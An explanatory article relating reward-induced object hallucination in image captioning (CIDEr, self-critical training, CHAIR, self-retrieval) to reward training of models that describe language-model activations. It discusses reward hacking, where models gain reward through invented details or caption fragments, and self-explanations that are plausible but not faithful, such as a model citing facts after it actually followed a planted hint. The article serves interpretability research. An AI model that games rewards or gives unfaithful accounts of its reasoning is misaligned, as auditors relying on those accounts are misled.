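# What image captioning's hallucination problem teaches about rewarding AI models' self-explanations

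## Describing an image and describing an internal state

Image captioning is the task of describing a picture in a sentence or short paragraph. It is well documented that captioning models mention things the picture does not show, and researchers found that some ways of rewarding a model during training made this problem worse while others reduced it. Researchers now train language models on a similar task, describing in ordinary English what is happening inside a language model, often the same one. Some reward these descriptions much as others once rewarded captions. Whether the findings from captioning apply here depends on how similar the two tasks are.

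### From picture to caption

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) breaks almost every model that handles both images and text into three steps: encoding the raw signal, reasoning over the result, and decoding it into an output. In a common design, the encoder cuts the picture into square patches, say 16 pixels on a side, and turns each patch into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, then updates each patch's vector with information from the others, so that the vector for a patch of brown fur also reflects the dog around it.

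A language model does the decoding, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the picture and the words so far. The program picks one token, appends it and repeats. *Modality-Aware Feature Matching in Visual and Vision-Language Applications* (2025) recounts that Show and Tell, an influential early system, also worked word by word but encoded the whole picture as a single vector.

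The vision encoder and the language model usually come from separate training runs, so something has to translate between them. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) trained only that translator, a three-layer network, and left everything else frozen. A judge model gave the resulting captions an average of 6.0 out of 10, against 8.5 for an off-the-shelf system. The captions were passable even though the language model had learned everything from text alone, including what kitchens usually contain.

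### What an activation is

A language model that never sees a picture is also full of vectors. Each token of its input starts as a vector from a lookup table, and each layer of the network adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update for layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h′_ℓ is the sum of the first two terms. The attention part brings in information from other positions in the text. The MLP part (multi-layer perceptron, a small network) works on each position separately and often supplies stored facts. Nothing overwrites the running total, so the vector at any layer equals the starting vector plus everything the layers have added up to that point.

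An activation here is that vector at one layer and one position. The word "bank" starts from the same table entry in a sentence about loans and in a sentence about rivers, but a few layers later the two vectors differ because attention has added information from the neighboring words. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, an activation has about 4,000 numbers. A person can't interpret them by reading down the list because, as Barez and colleagues explain, a single number in a network often responds strongly to several concepts with no evident connection.

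### Two things that go by the name of self-explanation

The more familiar kind of self-explanation takes place in conversation, when a user asks a chatbot why it answered as it did and it replies with more text. For example, a multiple-choice question about the first US president might include a stray note, "Hint: B", and the model might pick B. When the user asks why, the model may cite historical facts. If it changes its answer when the hint is deleted, those facts were at most part of the reason. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) observes that such explanations are often plausible but may have no relation to the computation that produced the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that asking for an explanation may itself change the decision.

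Some conversational explanations report a state without giving reasons, as when a model writes "I'm uncertain". These reports were no more reliable in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), where changing the framing shifted them although the model's functional state stayed the same. Conversational explanations do carry information, however. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models tried to predict a given model's behavior, first without its explanations and then with them. For the best-performing models, the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. But an explanation can help predict behavior without describing how the model arrived at it.

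In the newer kind of self-explanation, researchers run a model, the target, on some text and copy one or more of its activations. They insert these into a second model's prompt, where word vectors would normally go, and train that model to describe their content in words. The second model typically receives the activations and perhaps a question, but not the text the target was processing. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) uses a copy of the target as the second model. In one of its examples, the target is told to imagine that it is a pirate and then asked about the color of the sky. The second model receives activations from the question about the sky, is asked how the assistant will speak, and learns to answer "Like a pirate".

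This is "self"-explanation only in a loose sense, as Li and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. The copy begins with the target's weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets), but fine-tuning changes the copy and not the target. The describer can also be a different model. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) reports a test in which a small Qwen model described activations from a Llama model and scored 0.274 for overlap with the correct answers, compared with 0.286 when a Llama model described its own. Li and colleagues, however, found that models explain themselves better than other models explain them. After reviewing this and some contrary results, Barez and colleagues judge that such privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favorable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

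### Learning from examples and learning from reward

A captioning model can learn by imitation. The researcher supplies pictures, each with a reference caption that a person wrote, and training adjusts the weights so that every word of the reference becomes more probable given the picture and the words before it. In symbols, training minimizes

−Σ log p(y_t | y_1 … y_{t−1}, source)

where y_t is the word at position t of the target text. Krojer and colleagues used this loss with an image as the source. Li and colleagues used the same loss to teach a model about the inside of a language model, with a written explanation in place of the caption.

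*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces hallucination that originates in training data mainly to pairs in which the target text contains something its source does not support. A model trained to imitate enough of these pairs learns to add unsupported content too.

In reward training, the model has no text to copy. It writes several candidate texts for one picture or one activation, and a scoring procedure gives each a number. An update to the weights then makes the better candidates more likely and the worse ones less likely. If four captions score 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, the average is 0.5, so the update makes the last more likely and the first less likely, and leaves the middle two about the same. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train descriptions of activations this way in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised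 Explanations of LLM Activations*. Almost anything that yields a number can serve as the score: word overlap with a reference, another model's opinion, or the result of an experiment. The weakness is that one number covers the whole text, so if a caption scores 0.8 with an invented object in it, the update makes the invented object more likely too.

Left to itself, a model in reward training can drift into strange prose that happens to score well. The usual restraint is a KL penalty (after Kullback and Leibler, who devised the underlying measure), a cost for moving away from the word probabilities of an earlier version of the model. For a sampled text z, the model in effect receives

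reward(z) − β · log( p_new(z) / p_old(z) )

where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the earlier version would have written z one time in a thousand and the new one writes it one time in ten, the logarithm is about 4.6, and z has to earn at least that much, multiplied by β, to be worth writing. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), the earlier version is the model as it stood after a first round of imitation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues depend on the penalty, together with that first round, to keep their descriptions readable, since nothing in their reward asks for readable English. But the penalty protects only the manner of the text. A false statement in the style of the earlier model costs very little.

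### Words for text that departs from its source

In captioning, hallucination means content that the image does not support, such as a bowl of fruit in the caption for a photograph of a bare counter. Ji and colleagues apply the word to generated text in general, and separate output that contradicts its source from output that the source neither confirms nor refutes. A caption that calls a blue car red contradicts the photograph. A caption that adds "on a Sunday afternoon" may be right, but nobody could tell from the photograph.

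The corresponding fault in a self-explanation is confabulation, which is content that the activation, or the text the model was reading, does not support. In an example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the model reads a passage about a historical dynasty, and the description of an activation may name a particular king whom the passage never mentions.

A self-explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computed, and plausible if it sounds right to a reader. In the quiz above, "I followed the hint" would be faithful, while the history lesson is only plausible. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that an explanation may be fluent and persuasive and still miss the computations that influenced the answer. Ji and colleagues use "faithful" more broadly, for any text that stays true to its source, and the narrower sense here treats the computation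 as the source. A description of an activation can be correct without explaining the answer. For example, an activation may contain the user's probable occupation even though the occupation had no influence on the answer. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* therefore presents its output as a readout of what an activation contains and says that this is not a causal explanation.

Grounding is the connection between a text and its source. A reward is grounded if the scoring uses the source or facts about it, for example by running an object detector on the photograph to check whether it shows a bowl. A reward that counts the words a caption shares with someone else's caption is not grounded, because the scoring doesn't use the photograph.

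Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. A captioning model that gains a point for every correct object and loses none for wrong ones can raise its score by listing a sink, a stove and a refrigerator for every kitchen, whatever the photograph shows.

### The comparison in a table

Researchers who work on activations have themselves compared describing activations to describing images. Pan and colleagues modeled their task on visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about a picture, and they write of "captioning" activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) aim for language models that accept activations as another type of input alongside text. The engineering is similar too, since *Universal Activation Verbalizer* feeds activations to its language model through the same two types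 of adapter that vision-language models use for pictures. A model that describes a single activation is perhaps closest to Show and Tell, which also worked from one vector.

| Role | Captioning | Self-explanation from an activation |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Image | Activation |
| Text about the source | Caption | Explanation |
| Text to imitate in training | Reference caption | Training label |
| Person who uses the text | Viewer | Auditor, who wants to know what the model is doing |
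| Person who can look at the source and check the text | The viewer, or anyone else with the picture | **No counterpart** |

The two cases in the third row are less alike than they look. Someone who writes a reference caption can see the photograph. Pan and colleagues obtained their labels from another language model, which saw the instructions in the target model's prompt but never had the activation. If the target model ignores its instructions, the label describes something that may not be in the activation, which is the mismatch between source and target text that Ji and colleagues warn about. Pan and colleagues ran into this problem and strengthened the wording of their prompts so that the target model would follow them more closely.

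The last row has an empty place because an auditor can print out all 4,000 numbers of an activation and still not know what they mean. Some claims can be checked indirectly. For example, anybody can search the passage about the dynasty for the king's name. But there is no passage to search for a claim that the model suspected a test and did not mention it, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the model's underlying beliefs unobservable. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, calls a good guess at the content of an activation "plausible" rather than "true" because there is no ground truth about the underlying computation to compare it with.

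## Rewarding resemblance to human captions raised hallucination

Anyone with the photograph can check whether a caption names something that isn't in it. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) counted how often leading captioning models of the time made this error. Training then commonly ended with a stage that rewarded captions for resembling ones people had written, as measured by a score called CIDEr. This stage raised the CIDEr score of every model tested, and in most cases the rate of invented objects rose too.

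### How CIDEr scores a caption

In *CIDEr*, Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014) aimed to measure how closely a caption matches what most people would write about the same image. They distinguish this from what people like, because the caption most similar to a typical human one is often not the one people judge best. They expected captions that scored high on similarity to be accurate too, which is reasonable if most people describe what is in the image.

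The calculation starts by cutting each caption into all its sequences of one to four words. "A dog on a beach" gives the single words, pairs such as "a dog", and so on up to "dog on a beach". Each sequence gets a weight, which is its share of the caption's sequences multiplied by

log( number of images / number of images with that sequence in a reference caption )

In a collection of 100 images, the logarithm is zero for a word that appears in the references for every image, so that word counts for nothing. The logarithm is 2.3 for a word that appears for ten images and 4.6 for a word that appears for only one. Rare words like "giraffe" therefore count much more than common words like "a".

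The weights of a caption form a vector with one entry per sequence. CIDEr compares the candidate's vector with that of each reference caption by cosine similarity, which is 0 if the two captions share nothing and 1 if they contain the same sequences in the same proportions. For sequences of n words and m references,

CIDEr_n(c, S) = (1/m) Σ_j g_n(c) · g_n(s_j) / ( ‖g_n(c)‖ ‖g_n(s_j)‖ )

where g_n(c) is the weight vector of the candidate caption c and g_n(s_j) that of the j-th reference. The final score is the average over n = 1, 2, 3 and 4. The image appears nowhere in the formula.

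Given 48 reference captions per image, CIDEr agreed with people 84% of the time about which of two captions was closer to the human ones. Vedantam and colleagues found that five references were too few to establish what most people would write, but MSCOCO, the standard captioning dataset, provides only five for each training image. They also worried that developers would game the metric, so they proposed CIDEr-D, a variant that limits the credit for repeating a phrase and penalizes captions much longer or shorter than the references.

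Neither safeguard does much to discourage inventing an object, and a small calculation suggests why. Suppose a reference caption contains six informative words of equal weight, and consider single words only. A caption containing only three of the six scores 3/√(3·6), or 0.71. If it adds an object that the reference mentions, the score rises to 4/√(4·6), or 0.82. If the reference doesn't mention the object, the score falls to 3/√(4·6), or 0.61. Adding the object therefore raises the expected score whenever the chance that it's in the reference is above about 46%. Real captions have unequal weights and longer sequences, so the threshold will vary, but nothing in the formula sets it near the level of certainty a reader would want. Scoring a self-explanation by its overlap with a written label would reward guessing in the same way. If the activation gave a 50% chance that the user was a nurse,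 saying so would raise the expected score.

### Training on the score

In imitation training, a captioning model learns to predict each word of a human-written caption from the words before it. In use, it has to continue from its own words, including its mistakes, which it was not trained to do. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, wanted to train the model on its own captions and directly on the metric used to evaluate it. Earlier attempts had been unstable because the score of a single sampled caption is of little use without something to compare it with.

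Their solution was to compare the model with itself. After a first round of imitation, the model writes two captions for each training image. For the greedy caption it takes the most probable word at every step, as the finished system would. For the sampled caption it draws each word at random according to its probability. The update follows the gradient of

L = −( r(sampled) − r(greedy) ) · log p(sampled)

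where r is the CIDEr-D score and p the probability that the model gives to the sampled caption. If the sampled caption scores higher than the greedy one, the update makes each of its words more likely in that position. If it scores lower, they all become less likely. Only captions that beat the system's current output receive any encouragement.

The method worked very well by the field's standards, raising the best CIDEr score on the public MSCOCO leaderboard from 104.9 to 114.7. (Tables give the score multiplied by 100, so 114.7 means 1.147.) Training on CIDEr also raised the other common metrics, BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR. But all four metrics compare the caption with reference captions, so their agreement was weaker evidence of better captions than it seemed.

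Rennie and colleagues ran into one case of reward hacking. In early runs, fragments such as "with a" and "and a" accounted for most of the gains, despite the safeguards in CIDEr-D. They fixed this by treating the end of a caption as a word, so captions that broke off midway lost credit. An invented bench is harder to notice than a dangling "with a" because the reader needs the picture as well as the text.

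To them, the new captions seemed more accurate and more confident. For a photograph of a blue boat in an odd place, a group of imitation-trained models with attention (a mechanism for focusing on parts of the image) produced "a blue of a building with a blue umbrella on it". After self-critical training, the group wrote that a blue boat was sitting on the side of a building. Simpler models without attention got the picture wrong both before and after, describing first a couple of parked bikes and then a statue of a man on a bike. The average log probability per word rose from −1.01 to −0.38, equivalent to a probability rising from about 37% to about 69%. In this example at least, confidence rose whether or not the caption was right.

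### Counting objects that are not there

To count inventions, Rohrbach and colleagues devised CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. It has two forms:

CHAIR_i = number of invented objects / number of objects mentioned

CHAIR_s = number of captions with an invented object / number of captions

CHAIR counts only the 80 kinds of object that have labels in MSCOCO. A list of synonyms maps words to these kinds, so that "player" counts as a person, and a special rule keeps "hot dog" from counting as a dog. An object counts as present if annotators labeled it in the image or if any of the reference captions mentions it. Both sources are necessary because annotators labeled dining tables but not coffee tables, and people who write captions leave out much of what they see. With only one source, CHAIR would have counted some objects as hallucinated when they were in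 the image.

CHAIR detects only hallucinated objects of 80 kinds, so it misses a wrong color, a wrong number of people or a wrong action. But it uses facts about the image that CIDEr ignores, and combining the two matches human ratings somewhat better than CIDEr alone. In a test with 500 images and captions from five models, the correlation between CIDEr and human ratings was 0.282, and adding the absence of hallucination to the score raised it to 0.321. Later researchers used CHAIR as a training reward.

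In one of their examples, the caption with a hallucinated object has the higher CIDEr. For a photograph of a woman on the phone, a model called Neural Baby Talk wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but there is no bench. One of the three objects it mentions (the woman, the phone and the bench) is hallucinated, so the caption's CHAIR_i is 1/3, yet its CIDEr is 0.87. Another model, TopDown, wrote "A woman is talking on a cell phone", which has a CHAIR_i of 0 and a CIDEr of only 0.54.

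Suppose these had been the sampled and greedy captions in self-critical training. The difference in reward would be 0.87 − 0.54 = 0.33, and the update would make every word of the first caption more likely, including "bench". If the roles were reversed, the difference would be −0.33 and the update would make the correct caption less likely. This is only an illustration, because these captions come from different models and self-critical training compares two captions from the same model.

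The word "bench" itself can't have raised the score, because no reference mentioned a bench. If one had, CHAIR would have counted it as present. The extra credit must have come from the rest of the caption, perhaps from "while sitting on a", which has to end in some piece of furniture. "Bench" shares in that credit because one score covers the whole caption.

### What the reward did to hallucination

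Rohrbach and colleagues compared versions of the same models before and after self-critical training on a standard test set of 5,000 MSCOCO images. They generated captions with beam search, which tracks several partial captions at once (here five) and returns the most probable complete one. The models differ mainly in how they receive the image. FC receives a single summary of it before the first word, while LRCN receives one at every word. Att2In and TopDown use attention over regions of the image, and TopDown-BB uses attention over regions proposed by an object detector. Neural Baby Talk builds its captions around detected objects, and the study includes only its imitation-trained version.

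| Model | Second training stage | CIDEr | Captions with an invented object (CHAIR_s) | Invented share of objects mentioned (CHAIR_i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | Self-critical | 90.8 → 93.0 | 17.7% → 17.7% | 12.6% → 12.9% |
| FC | Self-critical | 95.8 → 103.9 | 15.4% → 14.4% | 11.0% → 10.1% |
| Att2In | Self-critical | 102.0 → 106.7 | 10.8% → 12.2% | 7.9% → 8.4% |
| TopDown | Self-critical | 107.6 → 117.2 | 8.4% → 13.6% | 6.1% → 8.8% |
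| TopDown-BB | Self-critical | 113.7 → 120.6 | 8.3% → 10.4% | 5.9% → 6.9% |
| Neural Baby Talk | None | 105.1 | 7.4% | 5.4% |
| GAN | Adversarial | 100.4 → 79.3 | 10.7% → 8.2% | 7.7% → 6.5% |

TopDown shows the effect most clearly. Its CIDEr score rose by almost ten points, while the number of captions with an invented object rose from roughly 420 of the 5,000 to roughly 680. Anyone comparing the two versions by CIDEr alone would have preferred the second.

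However, hallucination barely changed in LRCN, and FC invented fewer objects after self-critical training. Rohrbach and colleagues don't explain the exception. FC gets limited information about the image, so it may have been making many guesses that were wrong more often than right. Training on CIDEr discourages guesses that inaccurate and rewards only better ones.

Hallucination rates also depend on how captions are generated. The self-critical version of Att2In invented an object in 12.2% of captions with beam search, but in only 10.8% with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable word at each step. Imitation-trained models always did better with beam search. With greedy decoding, therefore, Att2In would have shown no increase by this measure.

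The model in the last row of the table was trained as part of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a second network learns to tell human captions from generated ones and the captioning model is rewarded for passing as human. This also rewards resemblance to human captions, but not sharing words with particular ones. Hallucination fell. CIDEr also fell, by 21 points, although an earlier human evaluation had found the captions of comparable quality. Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that people rarely mention absent objects, so an invented object helps the second network recognize a caption as generated. If they are right, the increased hallucination in the other rows came from measuring resemblance by word overlap, not from rewarding resemblance itself. But this evidence comes from one model, whose developers supplied the captions.

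### Later models, same reward

Biten, Gomez and Karatzas (2021), in *Let there be a clock on the beach*, trained two captioning models themselves and got a similar but smaller effect. For UpDown, which has the same design as TopDown-BB, self-critical training raised CIDEr from 108.4 to 121.5 and the share of captions with an invented object from 10.1% to 11.9%. For AoA, a transformer-based model, CIDEr rose from 111.0 to 127.2 and the share of captions with an invented object from 9.1% to 9.6%, but the share of mentioned objects that were invented fell slightly, from 6.2% to 6.1%. These were all greedy captions, so beam search can't have caused UpDown's increase in hallucination.

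Biten and colleagues also gave the models a list of the objects in the image, taken from human labels during training and from an object detector during testing. With the list, UpDown had a much lower rate before self-critical training, 6.4%, which fell to 5.9% afterward. AoA still got worse, rising from 7.1% to 7.8%. When the list came from human labels in testing too, self-critical training improved both models, UpDown from 4.5% to 3.5% and AoA marginally from 4.4% to 4.3%. Perhaps the reward does less harm when the model has less to guess about what is in the picture.

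One might expect larger models to be less uncertain. In *Plausible May Not Be Faithful*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested several models that had learned from millions of image-text pairs before any captioning training. They used images from MSCOCO and from NoCaps, which includes many kinds of object that MSCOCO captions don't cover.

| Model and test images | CIDEr before → after | Captions with an invented object, before → after |
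|---|---|---|
| VinVL Base, MSCOCO | 129.3 → 140.4 | 10.0% → 10.9% |
| VinVL Base, NoCaps | 83.1 → 87.5 | 21.2% → 32.1% |
| OFA Large, MSCOCO | 140.5 → 149.5 | 8.9% → 8.1% |
| OFA Large, NoCaps | 103.2 → 113.1 | 10.2% → 12.4% |

On MSCOCO, the increase in hallucination had almost disappeared, and OFA Large, one of the strongest models, even hallucinated less. On unfamiliar images, both OFA Large and VinVL Base hallucinated more, and VinVL Base invented an object in almost a third of its captions. CIDEr, which measures resemblance to human captions, rose on those images too. A developer who trained and tested only on MSCOCO would have missed most of the added hallucination, even if they had measured it with CHAIR.

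In the examples that Dai and colleagues give, the wrong details look like guesses. Before self-critical training, VinVL Base correctly described a green waste container with a face painted on it. Afterward, its caption mentioned "a picture of a dog". OFA Large's caption changed from a dresser with a bunch of drawers to a chest of drawers with a mirror on top. There was something on top of the dresser, but it wasn't a mirror.

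### Where the invented objects come from

The simplest explanation is that CIDEr barely penalizes captions for mentioning objects that aren't in the image. Rohrbach and colleagues calculated the correlation, across individual captions, between each metric's score and the absence of invented objects.

| Metric | FC captions | Att2In captions | TopDown captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPICE | 0.318 | 0.284 | 0.215 |
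| CIDEr | 0.258 | 0.228 | 0.185 |
| METEOR | 0.240 | 0.210 | 0.168 |

A correlation of 0.185 means that CIDEr accounts for about 3% of the variation in whether a TopDown caption contains an invented object. The correlation is weakest for TopDown, which is the best of the three models and the one that self-critical training harmed most. SPICE, a metric that compares the objects, attributes and relations in a caption with those in the references, does a little better but still relies on reference captions. Even at similar SPICE scores, FC captions contained more invented objects than TopDown captions.

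They then modified TopDown so that it could not name absent objects, by setting the probability of those words to nearly zero. The modified model writes the same caption as the original until the first hallucinated object, then diverges. In one case, the original put a nonexistent cat on a bed and got a CIDEr score of 69.7, while the modified model described the bed with its blanket and pillow and got 52.5. In another, the original wrote "A cat laying on the ground with a frisbee" for a picture of some other animal and scored 37.0. The modified model called it a black and white animal, left out the frisbee, which was really there, and scored 17.4. These pairs resemble the comparison in self-critical training more closely than the bench example does, since both captions come from essentially the same model. They are selected examples, but in both, the caption with the nonexistent cat would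 have earned the higher reward.

A weak penalty lets invented objects survive training, but which objects a model invents depends largely on habits of language. To study this, Rohrbach and colleagues built two reference models, one that predicts objects from the image alone and one that predicts the next word from the preceding words alone. An error's image consistency is the probability that the image model gives to the wrong word. Its language consistency is 1/R, where R is the wrong word's rank among the language model's guesses. For example, one captioning model described a plate of broccoli and added a fork that wasn't there. The image model's guesses were a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. The language model, given the caption up to the last word, ranked "fork" first, so the error's language consistency is 1.

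They applied both scores to a series of simplified versions of TopDown. Removing the attention mechanism raised the share of captions with an invented object from 10.8% to 14.2%, and removing the detailed map of image features that attention works on raised it to 25.7%. The more objects a version invented, the more its errors resembled the language model's and the less they resembled the image model's. As FC trained, its errors became less like the language model's and more like the image model's, which suggests that a captioning model learns to write fluently before it learns to use the picture. This experiment varied the model's design, not its reward, so it doesn't show directly that CIDEr training makes a model depend more on language.

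The invented objects are what one would expect from such habits. Furniture made up 20% to 50% of them, depending on the model, and dining tables were the most common single item for every model except the GAN. The words "sitting" and "top" often came just before an invented table, and "kitchen" before an invented sink. Models also invented laptops in pictures of cats and surfboards in pictures of beaches. Biten and colleagues blame the training images, in which the same objects often appear together. They reduced hallucination by editing captions and object labels to break up these pairs, for example by changing a caption about a person playing with a dog so that a fork plays with the dog.

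If a model relies on familiar combinations of objects, it should do worse when the combinations are unfamiliar. Rohrbach and colleagues tested this with a split of MSCOCO in which the pairs of objects in the test captions never occur together in the training captions. The share of captions with an invented object rose from 8.4% to 11.3% for TopDown and from 15.4% to 21.3% for FC, both trained by imitation only. Biten and colleagues found that the rate for UpDown and AoA was about two percentage points higher than usual on test images with pairs that rarely appear together, which made up almost a quarter of the total. Relying on familiar combinations is thus a problem even before reward training. CIDEr training adds to it, most of all on unfamiliar images, as the NoCaps results show.

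One invention can lead to another, because a captioning model takes its earlier words as given when it chooses the next one. When Rohrbach and colleagues compared TopDown with the version that couldn't name absent objects, the words after the invented object differed 47.3% of the time. For example, an invented cat could lead to an invented chair, or an invented dog to a frisbee. Inventions also tended to come late, on average at the sixth word of a nine-word caption, when the model already had several words to continue from. Models that describe activations also write one word at a time, and their descriptions are often longer than nine words, so one invention could lead to another there too.

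### Rewards for right answers in current models

Researchers continued to train captioning models on CIDEr, with small changes to the baseline that each caption's score is compared with. Luo (2020), in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, replaced the greedy caption's score with a different baseline and got better results without extra computation. *Towards Retrieval-Augmented Architectures for Image Captioning* (2024) uses the average score of the sampled captions as its baseline.

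Reward training of current vision-language models often relies on a closely related method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer's reward R_i is adjusted to

A_i = (R_i − average of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The main difference is in the reward, which typically checks whether the final answer is correct and whether the text has the required format. The reasoning that leads up to the answer can mention anything. For the question of hallucination this resembles CIDEr in one respect, since the scoring never looks at the image.

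Zhang, Peng and colleagues tested how much the image contributes to this kind of training in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model, on about 2,100 geometry problems and replaced every diagram with a blank image or the diagram from another problem. The model had to invent the missing figure to reason about it. Its accuracy on test problems with the correct diagrams still improved, in some cases more than with normal training. Whenever an invented figure happened to lead to the right number, the reward reinforced the reasoning that contained it. The reward can therefore teach a model to reason better without teaching it to look at the image. The experiment doesn't establish that the trained model hallucinates more when it describes ordinary pictures.

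Some evidence suggests that training a model to reason can make it worse at reporting what an image shows. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from. On five sets of questions about what is visible in an image, all eight did worse than the originals, and models that had first imitated worked examples of reasoning did worse than those trained with rewards alone. The reasoning models also gave less attention to the image and more to the instructions, and this shift was greater when the reasoning was longer. In one example, a reasoning model counted three people in a picture of four.

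Liu and colleagues point out that their evidence is observational. They compared finished models from different teams, trained on different data, and retrained none of them. Training models to imitate long reasoning did more damage than reward training alone, so the reward is unlikely to be the whole cause. They also count any wrong answer about the image as a hallucination, a much broader definition than CHAIR's.

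In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained three current models with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and rewarded only correct answers. In this most recent measurement, which uses CHAIR itself, the share of image descriptions with an invented object fell rather than rose in all three models.

| Model | Before | After DAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 36.8% | 34.2% |
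| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 33.4% | 30.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 29.6% | 28.8% |

The training questions probably account for much of the difference from the other two studies. Most of them addressed hallucination directly by asking the model to say whether a claim matched the image or to correct a false one, and people had reviewed the answers against the image. A model can't do well on such questions for long without using the image, so rewarding correct answers indirectly rewards using it. Rewarding correct answers to geometry problems often doesn't have this effect. Whether reinforcement learning on final answers raises hallucination therefore seems to depend on the questions, and perhaps on how much long reasoning the model learns during training.

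As CHAIR fell, the remaining errors may have become harder to spot. Pang and colleagues showed ten people false sentences from LLaVA-OneVision's descriptions next to the images, using a hundred sentences from each version of the model. People recognized 70% of the false sentences from the original model but only 60% of those from the trained one, and they took slightly longer to judge the latter. With so few sentences, the difference could be partly chance, and the researchers tested only one model this way. But it makes sense that training would first remove obvious errors, such as calling a cloudy sky clear, before those that take close inspection to detect, such as wrongly calling a boat wooden.

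To counter this, they added a larger penalty for wrong answers to questions that people had often got wrong. People then recognized 77% of the remaining false sentences, and CHAIR stayed below the original level for all three models. The penalty weights came from 65 volunteers, who had up to 20 seconds to compare each claim with its image.

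## Rewarding captions that identify their image

CIDEr scores a caption without using the image. A more direct approach rewards a caption for how much of the image a second model can recover from it. That model may have to pick the image out of a set, redraw it, or answer questions about it. A simpler version only scores how well the caption and image match. Rewards for picking out the image reduced the number of invented objects, most clearly when training was short. Rewards for redrawing it did too, in a design that penalized individual words. Matching scores made captions more specific but often garbled. Question-answering rewards improved answers about what an image shows, but the evidence doesn't extend to the captions themselves.

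### Picking the image out of a set

*Show, Tell and Discriminate* (2018) used an early version, called self-retrieval. The caption serves as a search query and gets a higher reward if it matches its own image better than it matches the other images in the training batch. In *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning* (2023), Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues used a ready-made retrieval model for the search. They wanted to make captions less vague, since a model that imitates human captions tends to write things like "a dog on a beach", which fits thousands of pictures.

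Gaur, Singh and Tapaswi (2024), in *No Detail Left Behind*, examined this design closely. The retriever is CLIP, a model that learned from image-text pairs on the web to give an image and its own text similar vectors. The reward is

R(c, i, D) = log( e^sim(c, i) / Σ e^sim(c, i′) )

where c is the caption, i its image, D the other images (the distractors) and sim the cosine similarity of the two vectors. The sum runs over i and all the distractors. The fraction can be read as the probability that the retriever picks the right image, so the reward is zero when the choice is certain and negative otherwise. The captioning model doesn't see the distractors when it writes. It has to learn which details usually set an image apart.

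### A false detail that picks the right image

This formula does not measure whether the caption is true. Suppose we have four photographs of a dog on a beach. The target also shows a red plastic lid in the sand. Of the other three, one also shows a piece of driftwood, one shows a person, and one shows nothing else. The similarity scores below are made up and use a larger scale than real cosine similarities to keep the arithmetic simple.

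| Caption | Lid (target) | Driftwood | Person | Nothing else | Chance of picking the target | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog on a beach | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 25% | −1.39 |
| A dog on a beach with a red frisbee | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60% | −0.51 |
| A dog on a beach with a red lid | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 87% | −0.14 |
| A dog and a person on a beach | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 10% | −2.34 |

None of the photographs contains a frisbee, but only one contains something round and red, so the word "frisbee" helps the retriever choose correctly. The frisbee caption fits the target less well than the plain caption does (1.5 against 2), but it earns more because it fits the other three images even less well. "A red lid" would earn the most, but a model that can't identify the object may never write that. Training will then favor the frisbee caption over the plain one, even though the frisbee caption is false.

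The last row shows why the reward can still reduce hallucination. The invented person appears in one of the other photographs, so the retriever picks that photograph and the caption earns the lowest reward. A false detail is not penalized when it resembles something in the target and little in the distractors, so a caption can identify its image without describing it truthfully. The same is true of a description of an activation when the reward depends on rebuilding the activation.

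A true caption can also fail to identify its image. *Learning Visual Composition through Improved Semantic Guidance* (2024) gives examples in which a retrieval model searched with a human-written caption and returned the wrong image, which the caption also described well. Under self-retrieval, such a caption would lose reward because it is true of both images.

### What self-retrieval did to captions

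Gaur and colleagues used ClipCap, a small captioning model that connects CLIP's image encoder to the language model GPT-2. They trained it first by imitation and then with the self-retrieval reward, using 99 random distractors per image. In the basic version, they adjusted only the language model and the connecting network, not the image encoder. After 20 passes through the training images, CLIP ranked the right image first for 83.7% of captions, up from 76.5%. They also counted invented objects in captions for 10,000 MSCOCO images.

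| Training | CIDEr | Invented objects | Captions with an invented object | Invented share of objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 107.8 | 1,255 | 11.7% | 8.4% |
| Self-retrieval, 20 epochs | 108.2 | 1,033 | 9.8% | 7.0% |
| Self-retrieval, 100 epochs | 92.4 | 1,102 | 9.6% | 7.3% |

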